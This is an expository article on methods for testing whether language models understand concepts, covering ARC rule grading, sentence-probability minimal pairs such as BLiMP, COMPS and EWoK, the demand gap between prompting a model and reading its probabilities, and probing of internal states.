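At medium effort and without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right in text but only 5.6% in images, while people got 73%. Access to Python made little difference in text (75.6%) but raised accuracy on images to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing code to read the grids.

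The researchers graded the rules of all three models in the condition with Python. Combining their figures for right and wrong grids gives these percentages of the 480 test grids:

| Model and format | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
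| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 18.5 | 35.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 68.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 5.6 | 68.1 | 2.7 |

In text, o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of its correct grids. It got the grid right far more often than it stated the intended rule, so its accuracy overstates how often it found the designers' concept. The same is true of Gemini but not, on balance, of Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it got the grid right. o3 and Claude are tied on their rules, although o3 leads by 20 points in accuracy. Formatting explains some of Claude's low accuracy. Without tools, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers also accepted grids in other formats.

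When the tasks were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy here understates their grasp of the concepts, probably because they misread the images. About half of o3's responses and three-quarters of Gemini's contained errors such as a misjudged grid size or slightly misplaced objects.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with three other sets of visual puzzles. They had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. When a model then solved the puzzles with the help of these descriptions, accuracy rose considerably. A strong model writing the descriptions and a weak one doing the reasoning did nearly as well together as the strong model alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning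 and traced about 80% of failures to perception errors.

That 80% probably overstates how many failures better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perceiving the examples comes first. If a model misread an example, the failure therefore counts only as perceptual, even if the model would also have missed the rule. Some of these perceptual failures may also be conceptual. ARC's creator, François Chollet, counts seeing a scene as a set of objects among the basic knowledge that his puzzles require, so a model that sees only scattered cells where a person sees a square may lack part of what the test is meant to measure.

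### Whether the model used the rule it stated

A stated rule is evidence about competence only if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described what the model had done in its output grid. The rules matched the grids in 92–98% of the cases they could judge, depending on the model and the format.

This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but it doesn't show that the models used them. The researchers compared each rule with a single grid, and different rules can produce the same grid, as with the row 3 6 8. A model could also find the answer another way and then write a rule that fits it. A stricter check would be to give the model more grids where its stated rule and the intended rule lead to different answers, and see which rule it follows.

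The rules also vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The share of rules receiving each grade hardly changed between runs, but a model's rule received the same grade all three times in only 54–56% of cases. In *PotARCin*, too, models sometimes broke a rule they had written correctly. A rule that describes one answer well may therefore be a poor guide to the model's next answer.

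Longer written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right, and vice versa. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined 83 ARC puzzles that GPT-4o had solved. For 35 of them, the model's written solution process was wrong and could not have led to the right grid. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) found the opposite problem in logic questions that separate what an operator does from its name. The written reasoning was correct for all 31 wrong answers on one kind of problem and for 17 of 19 on another. Models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning, which limits any method that grades written reasoning.

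### A shortcut or a different competence

When o3 produced a wrong grid in text, its rule was correct-unintended 52% of the time, meaning that it fitted every example but was not the one the designers had in mind. The examples don't strictly exclude such rules, and Beger and colleagues don't call them mistakes. ARC relies on a convention that a simple rule about objects, numbers and space is better than a complicated one. People seem to share it, since at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test grids.

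People's errors rarely look like o3's. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers that 1,387 people gave to the original ARC puzzles. They started from a program that solves the puzzle, had a language model edit a few lines, and kept the edited program only if it reproduced a person's wrong grid exactly. They found such a program for 49% of the errors. Of these, 20.9% matched a program that fitted some of the examples, and only 1.7% matched one that fitted them all.

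The contrast with o3's 52% is striking, but the comparison is loose because the puzzles are different and a program that reproduces a person's error may not be the rule that person had in mind. The method is also biased against the kind of rule that o3 tends to write. Edited programs cannot be longer than the original, so LeGris and colleagues could not have found many of the rules that are more complicated than the intended one.

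Dismissing all correct-unintended rules because they are unlike a person's would be mechanistic chauvinism. Some of these rules may work wherever the concept applies, while others work only on the chosen puzzles. In a puzzle on "inside and outside", Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers graded this as unintended because it uses neighbouring cells instead of containment. But being connected to the edge is arguably what "outside" means on a grid, and the rule might work for shapes Gemini had never seen.

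Claude's rule for a stack of overlapping shapes is much less defensible. To find the shape at the bottom, it picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for the examples and all the puzzle's test grids because the shapes on top hid parts of the one below. It would fail if a shape on top was itself full of gaps. This rule is a shortcut, but the first may reflect a different competence, so the 28.5% of unintended rules for o3 can't be read as its rate of shortcuts.

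Rules that depend on the digits are the clearest shortcuts. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation puzzles from ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models too dependent on the digits.

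Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, which would be a task demand. A better test would keep the digits but assign them to the colours at random. If 4 becomes 9, the example 2 4 7 turns into 2 9 7, and the right output is 9. "Take the middle colour" still gives 9, but Claude's rule now gives 7.

In *PotARCin*, models write each rule as a program that the researchers can run on new grids, so no one has to judge which concept the rule uses. But the researchers still have to decide which grids are a fair test. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One program for generating new grids keeps that width, while another also makes wider grids and extends the rule to them. When Beger and colleagues used the broader generator for all the puzzles, the models' success rate at writing the rule fell to about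 3%. They concluded that nobody could reasonably infer such broad versions of the rules from the examples.

### How much depends on the graders

For the rules in plain English, one member of the team proposed a grade and a second reviewed it, and the whole team discussed the doubtful cases. To check the reliability of the grades, four members independently graded the same 192 rules. On average, two graders agreed on 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.70. With chance agreement of about 49%, which these figures imply, the calculation is

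κ = (0.848 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.70

This is respectable, but a single grade is not very reliable. Random disagreement would largely average out over hundreds of rules, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between models and people. Gaps and selection in the human data are more of a concern. Among people's correct grids, 74.0% came with an intended rule and 7.3% with an unintended or incorrect one, but the researchers could not classify the remaining 18.8%. Excluding those, 91% of people's rules were intended, compared with 73% of o3's. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, but even a milder one would shrink the difference.

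The 2023 study also excluded 55 of its 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. It asked for a rule only after a right answer, so its data don't show how often people find the right rule but still give a wrong answer. The participants saw images, while the models' unintended rules came mostly from tasks presented as text. Given rows of digits, people might look for patterns in the numbers too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that developers have used high scores on the same text format to claim humanlike reasoning. That answer defends their criticism of the scores, but it doesn't settle how the models compare with people.

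Grading by hand is slow, so *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a workshop paper from 2026, uses a second model as the judge. The first model attempted each of the 160 ConceptARC puzzles three times, and the judge scored that model's understanding from its written reasoning alone. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the judge found flawed reasoning behind a right answer or sound understanding behind a wrong one. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle were inconsistent 34% of the time.

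In the hand-graded study, the mismatch in text was about 23% for both o3 and Claude by a similar count. The higher figure may come from a different model or standard, but it may also include the judge's mistakes. If sound reasoning and right answers always went together, a judge that erred in 15% of cases would still report a 15% mismatch. A judge model therefore needs the same check as the human graders, on a sample that people have graded independently.

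### Newer models and ten tests of each rule

Models have improved since o3. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested several open-weight models on text versions of the original puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B got 86.7% of the grids right and Gemma4-31B got 79.0%, both more than people got right on their first guess. But the puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers therefore built a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. On these, Qwen's accuracy fell to 63.5% and Gemma's to 58.0%, although the researchers judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones.

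Prior exposure is a plausible reason for the drop, but task demands also contribute. Qwen's score on counting puzzles fell from 91% to 33%. The original puzzles usually require the count to be drawn as a separate bar, while the new ones require coloured stripes over the input grid, so a model could count correctly and still draw the stripes wrong.

Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of three, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only by coincidence. Qwen solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. Unsolvable puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause of this gap, because two reviewers checked every puzzle and the models between them solved all ten grids in 68.9% of them.

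Too few examples may be part of the problem. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so in 58.3%. When there are only three examples, several rules may often fit them, or the model may learn only part of the right one.

The models may also group the puzzles differently from the designers. Qwen's internal states are more similar for puzzles that require the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles that share one of the 16 concepts. A model could therefore have an idea of "move" that it can reuse across puzzles but only a patchy idea of "inside".

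Testing a model on ten grids per puzzle can show that it is inconsistent but not why, since occasional slips would also make a model that knows the rule fail some puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues graded only the grids. If they had also collected a rule with each answer, they could have distinguished puzzles where the model kept the right rule but made a mistake applying it from puzzles where its rule covered only some cases.

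## Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences

A language model assigns a probability to any text it is given, so evaluators can test for a concept by comparing the probabilities of different sentences. Unlike the methods so far, this doesn't require the model to answer a question by choosing an option, filling in a grid or explaining a rule, so the model can't fail because it misread the instructions or used the wrong answer format.

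### From a pair of sentences to a score

The evaluator first writes a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the point being tested, one acceptable and one not. To test whether a model knows that verbs agree with their subjects, she might use "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". She runs the model on each sentence, records the log-probability of every token given the tokens before it, and adds these up. The model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. These figures are invented:

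| Token | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| cats | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| annoy / annoys | −9.0 | −11.5 |
| Tim | −8.2 | −8.6 |
| . | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Total | −28.0 | −30.9 |

The totals differ by 2.9, so the model gives the acceptable sentence about 18 times the probability of the other (e^2.9 ≈ 18). "The cats" doesn't affect the result because it adds the same amount to both totals. A model with no relevant knowledge would pass about half the pairs.

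Training teaches a model to predict text, so even a small model has most of the task skill this test requires, though shortcuts are still possible. The example comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known benchmark of this kind, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. When 20 people judged a sample of the pairs, their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model then tested, scored 81.5%.

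Warstadt and colleagues also tested a much simpler model, which predicts each word only from the four before it. It scored 61.2% overall but 79.5% on irregular verb forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle". A model can evidently get many of these pairs right just by learning which words tend to follow each other. The simpler model did no better than chance on pairs testing words like "ever", which usually need a negative elsewhere in the sentence, so success on those pairs is better evidence of grammatical knowledge.

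A program generated the pairs from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that this often yields implausible sentences with little variety in structure. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because a thousand pairs from one template may be little more than one test repeated with different words. Implausibility matters less because it affects both sentences in a pair. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but the ungrammatical version is equally odd.

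Evaluators still use the method for models that are too small to answer questions reliably. BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on limited text, and its smallest track allows only ten million words. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the 2026 competition uses BLiMP, along with COMPS and EWoK, which apply the same idea to other kinds of knowledge. Ten of the leading models in the ten-million-word track scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP.

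### Properties of concepts

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether models know the properties of 521 everyday concepts. In a typical pair, "A robin can fly" is true and "A penguin can fly" is false, but both are good English. The researchers scored only the property phrase and compared

log P(can fly | A robin) with log P(can fly | A penguin)

This comparison scores the same words in both sentences. If "robin" is a rarer word than "penguin", that lowers the probability of the whole sentence but isn't counted in the score.

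The result depends on which false sentence the evaluator picks. To test whether a model knows that zebras have stripes, COMPS pairs the zebra with the bat, chosen at random, and with the horse, the deer and the giraffe, which each resemble it in some way. Across the benchmark's 49,280 pairs, the accuracy of the 22 models tested fell by as much as 25 percentage points when the two concepts were similar. A model can pass the easy pairs by knowing only roughly what kind of thing a zebra is, so a high score is weak evidence of detailed knowledge unless the wrong alternatives are close to the right one.

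Misra and colleagues then tested models on made-up animals. A model should assign a higher probability to the statement that a wug can fly after "A wug is a robin" than after "A wug is a penguin". In the hardest version, the text introduces a wug that is a robin and a dax that is a penguin, and the researchers compare the probability that the wug can fly with the probability that the dax can. Many larger models did worse than chance when the dax came last, apparently because they assigned higher probabilities to statements about the most recently mentioned animal.

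The researchers counted only cases where the model had already preferred the true sentence about the robin, so most of these failures probably don't come from ignorance about robins. Keeping track of two invented names may be a task demand, in which case the text can add demands even when there is no question. But if the concept being tested is the inheritance of properties, keeping track of which animal is which is arguably part of it. The models date from 2022 or earlier.

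*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the test into 17 languages, tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared results from probabilities, direct questions and measurements of internal states. The model did worse in languages with little training text and in those that build words out of many parts. The paper describes comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, so word frequency can affect the scores again. "Toaster" and "coffee maker" may differ in how common they are and in how many tokens they take up, and these differences vary by language. Lower scores in some languages may therefore partly reflect the words rather than what the model knows.

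### The same sentence in two contexts

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, keep the whole scored sentence the same and change what comes before it. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on the right. Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities:

| Scored sentence | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
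|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali. | −14.2 | −16.0 |
| The piano is left of Ali. | −13.1 | −12.5 |

The first sentence fits the first context, and the model correctly gives it a log-probability 1.8 higher there than in the other context, which makes it about six times as likely (e^1.8 ≈ 6). The model also correctly gives the second sentence a higher probability after Ali turns right, so it gets a full point for the item. It would have got half a point if only one comparison had been correct.

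The table also shows why the evaluation compares each sentence's probability across contexts. After Ali turns left, the false sentence has a log-probability of −13.1 and the true one only −14.2, perhaps because "left of" was more common in the training text. An evaluator who compared the two sentences within that context would wrongly conclude that the model had misunderstood the scene. Comparing the same sentence across contexts removes this bias, and a model that ignores the context scores 50%.

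EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge. The 20 models tested had 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best model scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models averaged 86% on social interactions but 62% on spatial relations, where people scored 96%. These models are now old, but the results are still useful because every item has the same format, so a general weakness at the task would not explain the differences between areas.

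Keeping the sentence the same stops its wording from favouring either answer, but the wording can still make an item harder to process. Models did worse on items that were longer or used rarer words, even after Ivanova and colleagues adjusted for the subject area. Substituting other names and objects, which should make no difference, changed the overall accuracy of two models by up to seven percentage points.

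### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) contrasts measuring a model's probabilities with prompting it, and later comparisons build on this contrast. To find out whether a model knows that "keys" takes a plural verb, an evaluator can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or she can quote the phrase in a question and ask the model which word is likely to follow. Answering the question requires both knowledge of agreement and what Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgment, the ability to report on language when asked.

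They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. For each task, they read the models' probabilities directly and also asked the models three forms of question.

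The direct method nearly always did best. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words better when given an instruction. The two GPT-3.5 models also did relatively well when asked to choose between endings. Models that performed above chance did better when a question presented both sentences together instead of one at a time. The further the question and the task were from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

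Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest treating a model's probabilities for sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected any such distinction for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence.

The conclusion is better supported than the proposed definition. A model's answer to a question also comes from probabilities it computes, with the question included in the input. Nothing in the model marks the probability computed without the question as its real knowledge. Direct measurement is preferable because it adds fewer demands, but this has to be checked for each concept.

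In EWoK, Ivanova and colleagues also asked the models to rate how plausible each combination was from 1 to 5. Many models gave the same rating to everything, which earns half the points because each tie counts as half. When the researchers treated ties as failures, the best model at this task, Llama-3-70B, fell to 59%. MPT-7B fell to 2%, but it did comparably well when scored by probabilities, so its rating score is a poor measure of what it knows.

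### The demand gap

If questioning a model understates its knowledge, it should do so more for weaker models, just as difficult instructions are a greater obstacle for younger children. Hu and Frank tested this prediction with 13 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. They measured each of four abilities in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

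| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding | Does the gap depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy, with patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (z = 2.63, p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning, with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant effect |
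| Predicting the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after a question asking for it | Probability of the word straight after the passage | Yes (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Answer "1" or "2" when asked which is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Yes (z = 2.00, p = 0.046) |

The demand gap is the difference between the results of the less demanding and the more demanding method. For word prediction, it is a difference in log-probability. For the other three abilities, it is a difference in log odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. If a model gets 80% right by one method and 60% by the other, its gap is

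ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

In general, the less demanding method gave better results, and the gap shrank as models grew. Pythia's gap, however, stayed about the same at all sizes in both reasoning tests. In the grammar test, the gap was fairly flat for both Pythia and OLMo, which barely beat chance when asked. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia differed because it was trained on far less text than the other families.

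Guessing could produce part of this pattern without any hidden knowledge, because it helps a model choose between listed answers but hardly helps it write one. Suppose a small model knows the answer to 5% of the problems and a large one knows 60%, and both have perfect task skill. If they guess between two options whenever they don't know the answer, they get 52.5% and 80% right, but if they have to write the answer, they get 5% and 60%. Guessing alone then makes the demand gap 3.04 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one. Hu and Frank computed the gaps from accuracy without correcting for guessing, so their result for analogies may partly reflect it.

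The puzzles show another way that comparing listed answers can mislead. In one of them, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. Small models gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they gave much more to other, unusual answers. They passed the comparison without being close to solving the puzzle. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so performance did not improve with size, which may be why the predicted effect was not significant.

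Guessing can't explain the grammar result in the same way, because chance is 50% with both methods. But a p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence when a study runs four such tests. Word prediction provides the best evidence, because there are no options to guess between and the effect is clear. But it is also the task closest to what the models were trained to do, so the gap might be smaller for other kinds of knowledge.

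Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training, using the analogies and the word-prediction task. In both, the less demanding method gave better results earlier, and the difference between the methods depended significantly on how long the model had trained (z = 2.64, p = 0.008 for analogies; t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 for words). The probability of the last word soon levelled off at a high value when the researchers read it directly, but rose more steadily when they asked the model for the word. This is good evidence that the model could predict such words well before it could do so in response to a question, since differences between model families can't explain a result from a single model.

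### Models trained to follow instructions

The models people use today have been further trained to follow instructions, a step called post-training. This should make answering questions less demanding, and the relatively good answers of the GPT-3.5 models in Hu and Levy's study suggest that it does. But in EWoK, where six of the 20 models had been fine-tuned for instructions or chat, Ivanova and colleagues found that probabilities were a better measure than questions in nearly all cases, even for large and instruction-tuned models. The gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers used the same prompts for every model and for people, so prompts written for a particular model might have worked better.

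Post-training can also distort the probabilities. It trains a model to write helpful replies, which may make it worse at predicting ordinary text, as the results on equal practice suggested. A plain sentence with no user and no request is an unusual input for such a model. In EWoK, instruction tuning didn't consistently raise or lower the results from probabilities, so this may not matter much for short everyday sentences. Still, although reading probabilities was the less demanding method for the base models of 2024, an evaluator can't assume the same for a current chat model. She should use both methods, with a matched control for each.

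Another limitation is that the model scores a sentence in a single pass, so it cannot write out intermediate steps as it could when reasoning before an answer. This hardly matters for "A robin can fly." But to judge a sentence saying that a certain pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, the model would have to compare several payoffs while reading. If it failed, the evaluator would not know whether it lacked the concept or understood it but needed to write out the steps.

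### Length, word frequency and competing wordings

The probability of a text depends on more than the concept being tested. As with answer options, longer texts score lower, and so do texts with rare words. Several good wordings can also split the probability between them. Suppose a model completes "People watch television from the" with "sofa" (0.25), "couch" (0.25) and "bed" (0.30). It gives the right piece of furniture a total probability of 0.50, but an evaluator who compares only "sofa" with "bed" would count this as an error.

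Besides dividing by length, evaluators can subtract the score expected from the word frequencies alone, but designing items that need no correction is safer. BLiMP matches the length and nearly all the words of its sentences, while COMPS and EWoK score the same words on both sides of each comparison. Such designs work only if a small change to a text can express the concept, which is easier for "left" and "right" than for "irony".

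The alternatives can also cause problems. COMPS shows that performance depends heavily on how similar the wrong concept is to the right one, and the price puzzles show that a model can assign a higher probability to the right answer than to an alternative even when both probabilities are low. Models in *The Generative AI Paradox* were better at producing answers than at choosing among them, and Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the wrong options were deliberately difficult. Scores therefore depend on whether the evaluator writes alternatives to reveal a model's knowledge or to expose its limits.

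Evaluators often can't use this method on the models whose abilities matter most to the public, because the owners of many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities those models assign to text that an evaluator supplies. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped revealing these probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models for the same reason.

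### Whether probability shows knowledge of grammar

Linguists have long argued that a sentence can be improbable and still grammatical. In 1957 Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which hardly anyone had reason to say but English speakers recognise as well formed. Critics of minimal pairs therefore doubt that probability can reveal knowledge of grammar. Evelina Leivada and colleagues add that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a second one. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, a probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

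Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply with a simple theory of how sentences come about. A speaker has a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. Under some further assumptions, the log-probabilities of the grammatical sentence *s* and a version with one error, *s′*, are approximately

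log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A is roughly constant and reflects how many errors are possible and which other messages are close by. When one is subtracted from the other, the message disappears:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −(log ε + log A)

Suppose a common message has a log-probability of −10 when expressed grammatically, a rare one has −20, and a grammatical error lowers either by 5. The versions with errors then score −15 and −25. For each message, the grammatical version scores higher. But the ungrammatical version of the common message, at −15, scores higher than the grammatical version of the rare one, at −20, so no threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 showed this pattern when it gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

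Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. First, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, which they did. Second, the difference between the probabilities should match the difference in how acceptable people find the sentences, and the two differences were correlated. Third, both relationships should be weaker for pairs less closely matched in meaning. This was true of the first relationship in both languages, but of the second only in English.

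The third prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not in matched pairs. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This figure never exceeded 75%, even after corrections for length and word frequency, while accuracy on matched pairs was about 80%. Since random guessing would score 50% on both measures, the benefit of matching looks smaller than one would expect from the argument, although the two figures don't come from exactly the same sentences.

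This convincingly answers the demand for a threshold. Even a model that knew English grammar perfectly would fail that test if it had a realistic sense of what people talk about. But the theory doesn't show that a model that passes on the pairs knows the grammar. A model that had only learned which words tend to follow each other, like the crude model that looks back only four words, would also pass on many of them. The match with human judgements is stronger evidence, because it concerns how bad an error is as well as which sentence contains it.

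*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) supports the critics and examines whether differences in probability are a specific marker of grammaticality. The question is fair, since COMPS and EWoK work only because probability also drops when a sentence is false or implausible, as with the flying penguin. A drop in probability therefore doesn't indicate what is wrong with a sentence. The evaluator infers that from how she built the pair, and the inference fails if the sentences differ in another way she overlooked.

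Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for evidence that doesn't depend on sentence probabilities. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 25 base models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In one test, they used improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones as training examples. Classifiers that relied on probability should have performed badly after this training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. The models therefore appear to distinguish grammaticality from likelihood internally, at least to some extent, which weakens the claim that they can't tell the two apart.

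Li and Kim compared how well grammatical errors in the BLiMP pairs could be detected from a model's probabilities and from its internal states. Probabilities did better in small models, by up to 13.4 points, while internal states did better in some large ones, by up to 6.9. Some kinds of error were easier to detect from probabilities in nearly all the models, and other kinds were easier to detect from internal states. A model may therefore represent a grammatical distinction that has little effect on the probabilities it assigns, so a low score on minimal pairs doesn't prove that it lacks the concept.

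## Reading a concept from a model's internal states

Li and Kim used probes to detect grammatical errors. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept label from the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. Probing, like measuring sentence probabilities, doesn't require the model to answer a question.

### How to build a probe

In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues built probes for four abstract concepts: ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They wrote a definition of each concept, then took sentences from a free e-book library and had GPT-4o write two new texts modeled on each sentence, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake plans to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah only wants her followers to see something. GPT-4o also checked the labels, and the researchers kept only the pairs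 whose texts received opposite labels, which left 11,854 texts for ambition.

The researchers ran a model on each text and saved a vector from every layer, either that of the last token or the average over all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the texts, used 10% to adjust the training, and tested the probe on the remaining 20%. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

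P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, and training has produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant b of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, so the probe classifies the concept as present.

In Llama-3-8B, probes using vectors from the last token scored well above 50% at every layer except the input layer, where the vector depends only on that token and the score was close to chance. Accuracy remained good even when the researchers compressed the vectors to fewer than 80 numbers.

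A good score means that the labels can be predicted from the vectors, but the probe may be relying on something other than the concept. In the texts about ambition, words such as "aim" and "million" might be enough to predict the label. The evaluator can check this by training a second classifier on word counts alone. A good score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it writes.

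### The probe as a task

Predicting labels from vectors is also a task, and the labelled examples teach the probe how to do it. The vectors must preserve much of the text for the model to continue it sensibly. A powerful probe might therefore recover the words from the vectors and learn the concept from the labels, even if the model had never learned it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve all of the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task.

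They proposed a random-label control. In their main experiment, probes had to label every word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones.

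Suppose one probe scores 0.92 on the real labels and 0.85 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 0.07. It can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it predicts the real ones, so the 0.92 is weak evidence that the model's vectors encode the concept. A second probe scores 0.88 and 0.55, for a selectivity of 0.33, and is stronger evidence despite its lower score on the real labels.

Hewitt and Liang found differences of this kind when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018:

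| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it is easier to identify which word each of its vectors belongs to.

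### Limits of the random-label control

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control always gives it the same tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorising, which may be of little use in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity appeared to be misleading. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

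The control also works only if the same items recur. A word like "cat" appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can memorise its tag and use it again, but whole texts don't recur. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training texts and then tested the probes on the true labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on this test however well it can memorise, so a low score is little evidence against memorisation. They also compressed the vectors, which is the better check because a probe with fewer than 80 weights can hardly memorise thousands of texts.

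Selectivity doesn't detect shortcuts either. If a probe identifies ambition by the word "aim", it will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective. To rule this out, the evaluator needs test texts that contain only the cue or only the concept, as in the flipped pairs of images.

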